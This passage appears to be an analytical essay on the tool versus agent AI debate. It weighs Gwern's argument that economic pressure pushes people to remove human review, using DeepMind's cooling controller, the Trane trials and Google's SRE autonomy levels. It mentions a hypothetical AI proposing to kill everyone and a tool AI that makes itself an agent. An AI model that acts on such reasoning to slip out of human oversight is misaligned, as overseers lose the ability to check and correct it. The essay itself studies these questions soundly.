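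The terms "tool AI" and "agent AI" come from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticized the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between them. The LessWrong post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats his view as a forecast, because he also said that tools should be the "default picture" of how a general AI would work.

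Another post, *Tools versus agents*, compares Karnofsky's two kinds of AI, each of which he described as a program with two steps. Both programs first calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data. A tool AI then shows a person that action, its predicted effects and other high-scoring actions, while an agent AI carries the action out. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, and so could choose the safer version.

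The cooling system fits this description closely. P was energy efficiency, and the data came from the plant's sensors. In 2016 the software emailed its chosen settings to an operator, and in 2018 it sent them to the plant's local controller. The calculation stayed much the same, so at least in this case Karnofsky was right that engineers could change the last step separately. But his definition sets no minimum level of intelligence or ambition, so a program that adjusts a water temperature counts as an agent if it first works out the best temperature.

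### Why Gwern expects agents to win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people who could choose a tool AI mostly won't. The "want" in the title refers figuratively to pressure on the people who build and buy AI.

The pressure is partly economic. As software gets faster, the person checking it accounts for more of the remaining delay. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes the effect. If a fraction p of a job's time goes to a part that becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

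1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision. The program accounts for the other half, so p is 0.5. However fast the program becomes, p/s can only shrink toward zero, and the firm can never trade more than 1/0.5 = 2 times as fast as before. A competitor without a supervisor has no such ceiling.

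The formula also shows why the pressure to remove the supervisor grows as the program gets faster. At the start, removing the supervisor would double the speed of trading. If the program becomes ten times faster, a decision takes 55% of the original time with the supervisor and 5% without, so removing the supervisor would make trading 11 times as fast.

Human involvement can make a system less accurate as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, Gwern writes, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but writes that the pressure to adopt them "will always be there."

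Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their own data. An AI that only studies records can learn only from the situations they contain. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain few examples of what happens after one. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in those games.

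The advantage of choosing what to test can be very large on simple problems. Suppose a second pump saves energy above some unknown temperature, and an engineer wants to find that threshold among 1,000 possible values. Finding it from records taken at random temperatures could take around a thousand records. An engineer who can choose the temperature can test the middle value, discard the half that cannot contain the threshold, and repeat. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real plants have noisy sensors and many interacting settings, so the advantage would be smaller.

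The LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* has a similar title but makes a different argument. It argues that if somebody asks a very capable tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal, the best plan may be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal. The cooling case cannot test this idea because the software could choose only among equipment settings, and the operators proposed automating it.

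### What Gwern says about cooling

Gwern hardly uses the case. The essay mentions "datacenter & server cooling controllers" once, at the end of a list of uses for reinforcement learning that also includes compiler settings and video compression. The list draws on the views of Jeff Dean of Google Brain, another of the company's AI groups. Gwern does not discuss DeepMind's project there, or the change from advice to control. Gwern bases the economic argument on YouTube's recommendations, trading, aviation, chess and military drones.

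In online discussions of AI safety, others have cited the cooling system, alongside trading bots, as an example of advisory software being replaced by something more autonomous. They guess that Google switched because software can make many small adjustments that people would not bother with.

### Labor costs and competition

That guess is close to the reasons Google's staff gave. Dan Fuenffinger, the data center operator, wanted "energy savings with less operator overhead", according to VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018). He also mentioned finer adjustments and fewer mistakes, which are similar to the misclicks in Gwern's chess example.

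A rough calculation shows how much the labor could cost. Suppose an operator needs three minutes to review and enter each recommendation, and costs $50 an hour. Handling one recommendation every 15 minutes would take 4.8 hours a day and cost about $88,000 a year. Handling one every five minutes would take 14.4 hours a day and cost about $263,000 a year.

Suppose a site draws 30 MW and saves 1.6% of its electricity, equivalent to a 40% cut in cooling energy at a PUE of 1.12. At $25 to $40 per MWh, it would save about $105,000 to $168,000 a year. Labor for the 15-minute schedule would cost more than half of that, and labor for the five-minute schedule would cost more than the entire saving. The labor figures are invented, and Google was paying its operators anyway, so its real extra cost was probably lower. But the example shows how labor costs can cancel out a modest saving if a person has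 to carry out every step.

The case supports one part of Gwern's argument, that people become the expensive step in a process. Speed mattered less than it does in trading, where acting a moment too late means losing the deal to someone else. A cooling plant that adjusts ten minutes late only wastes a little electricity.

There is also little sign of pressure from rivals. Gao and his colleagues knew of nobody else who had run heavy industrial equipment from the cloud, so Google was not catching up with anyone. Saving 1 or 2% on electricity would not have decided whether the company kept its customers, either. But competition is only one of Gwern's reasons. Another is that people want results rather than advice, just as drivers would rather arrive than receive good directions, and the operators' request is a good example of that.

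Rule-based controls already ran the cooling plant mostly without people before DeepMind's system arrived. The advisory system gave people a role in carrying out its recommendations, and direct control removed that role. The manual stage therefore looks more like a trial period for new software than a long-standing human job lost to a machine. This makes the case weaker evidence that economics erodes human control, though it does show that people quickly tire of entering a computer's instructions by hand.

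### What the AI learned from its own data

The best evidence for Gwern's learning argument comes from the Trane trials. Luo and colleagues started with less than a year of records from the old rule-based controller. Many of that controller's settings never changed, and the others changed only when the weather or the demand for cooling did.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in such records. If a rule always starts a second pump in hot weather, recorded energy use will be higher whenever two pumps are running, but the chillers also work harder in the heat. Unless the records include hot days when only one pump ran, a network cannot determine how much of the extra energy went to the pump.

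Luo and colleagues' model failed to learn how the number of pumps sending water to the cooling towers affected energy use, even after they chose the networks' inputs more carefully and redesigned the networks. They then trained it only on data from periods when the AI was in control. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data, but the AI had used a much wider range of settings.

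Luo and colleagues offer the lack of variety in the old data as a hypothesis. The trials were too short to test each change to the system separately, so nobody knows how much this change helped. Still, the explanation is plausible and agrees with Lazic and colleagues' finding on Google's server floors that a model trained on three hours of deliberate random changes beat one trained on a week of ordinary records.

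Both results show that varied actions produce better data, but not that the AI has to carry out those actions itself. An advisory system could recommend an experiment and an operator could enter the settings, as Google's staff did in 2014 when they ran a site with warmer water for three weeks. But the Trane system collected about 300 samples a day at each site, and few operators would want to enter new settings that often. So in practice, much of the agent's advantage in learning comes from the labor it saves.

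Gwern also argues more generally that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose not to act. The essay adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time to benefit from its experiments. These conditions are hard to meet in a cooling plant. Luo and colleagues write that building managers expected the AI to match the old controller within a few weeks, while it was still collecting its first few thousand samples. Google restricted its system to a narrow operating range, which must have limited what it could try.

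Better learning also does not explain why Google made the switch, since the operators asked for automation to escape the manual work.

### How much of an agent is it?

With direct control, DeepMind's cooling system met Karnofsky's definition of an agent, but it was very different from the AI that worried him. It pursued one goal within limits that people had written, and operators could switch it off.

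The difference affects the economics because the value of a human check depends on what it might catch. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to "prevent human suffering" that proposes two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases. A person who read the plans before the AI acted would prevent a catastrophe. In a cooling plant, the local controller can block a dangerous water temperature, and one that is only inefficient wastes electricity for a few minutes. Google therefore gave up little safety by removing the person, and its decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do if human review were the only protection against a disaster.

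Gwern would answer that agency comes in degrees and tends to grow. Some evidence supports this. Google planned to widen its system's operating range, and the Trane version controlled more of the plant than the data-center version did. But even the Trane version left the number of chillers to hand-written rules, and a wider operating range would only let Google's system choose from more water temperatures.

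Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has argued that narrow systems can provide most of what people want from AI. Slate Star Codex's review of his 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, illustrates the idea with a superhuman translation app that handles hundreds of languages and has no wish to do anything else, even improve at translation. Gwern's essay summarizes the report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

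The cooling system fits Drexler's view at least as well as Gwern's. It acts without human approval, but it does only one job. To control the fans on the server floor, Google researchers built a separate controller with a different kind of model instead of broadening the DeepMind system's task. A passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* shows that Drexler does not deny that agents could be dangerous. The post's reply is that anyone who can build safe agents could probably use the same methods to build unsafe ones, whether or not the parts are tools.

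Another response to Gwern accepts that companies will build agents but disputes where the agents' intelligence comes from. On this view, almost all the computing behind a modern AI system goes into training a large model to make predictions from fixed data, and a small addition then turns the model into an agent. DeepMind's design roughly fits this description, since it uses neural networks to make predictions and a simpler procedure to choose the settings.

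The Trane results count against part of this response, since fixed records from the old controller were a poor basis for predicting the effects of new actions. But if the addition really is small, agents are cheap to make, which strengthens Gwern's economic argument. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AGI isn't just a technology* recalls that in 2020 it took only a few weeks for somebody to connect OpenAI's language model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are now building agents because they make business sense and users want them.

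### Other systems that stayed advisory

People cite DeepMind's cooling system because it went from giving advice to controlling the cooling directly. Advisory software that stays advisory gets less attention, so one well-known example cannot show how common the change is.

The rest of the data-center industry offers mixed evidence. Uptime Institute's Talib writes in *AI and cooling* that cooling is leading a shift toward automated and even unstaffed sites, but that trust is still an obstacle. In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine described Google's own operators as still reviewing and implementing the AI's recommendations, which conflicts with the 2018 announcement. The magazine may have used old information, or some sites may have kept the advisory version.

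Google's work on keeping its online services running makes a better comparison. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, describe the company's use of AI in site reliability engineering, the job of preventing and fixing failures in those services. They rank systems on a five-level scale, from fully manual (L0) to fully autonomous (L4). The cooling system's two versions match two of the middle levels:

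| Level | Who approves a change | Who carries it out | Cooling version |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person | A person | Advisory system, 2016 |
| L2 | A person | Software | None described |
| L3 | Software, within set bounds | Software | Direct control, 2018 |

An L2 cooling system would have let operators approve each change with a click. That would have eliminated typing and typing errors, but someone would still have had to watch for a new request every few minutes. Gamble and Gao do not mention trying it.

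The reliability work regularly uses L2. An agent called AI Operator investigates alerts and chooses a fix. It acts alone on minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. A separate program checks each action first and, if the risk looks high, sends it to a person even if it would normally run automatically. Engineers can also use a "Red Button" to pause everything the agents are doing.

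The stated reasons for giving these agents more autonomy are economic. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI coding tools to make software development four times as fast, and they want to support that without raising the cost of operations. They also warn that engineers who try to review every line of code will get tired and start approving it without really checking. Advice alone is still useful, since giving engineers a likely cause for each incident cut the average time to bring it under control by 10%.

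So the same company, under similar pressure, removed the person where mistakes did little harm but kept one where a mistake could take down a service. Gwern could reply that the second arrangement is temporary, and *AI in SRE* offers some support for this. It describes human approval partly as a short-lived stage for building trust, and agents can move up a level once they have a good enough record on tests that human experts have checked. If Gwern is right, the share of critical operations that need an engineer's approval should fall as those records improve.
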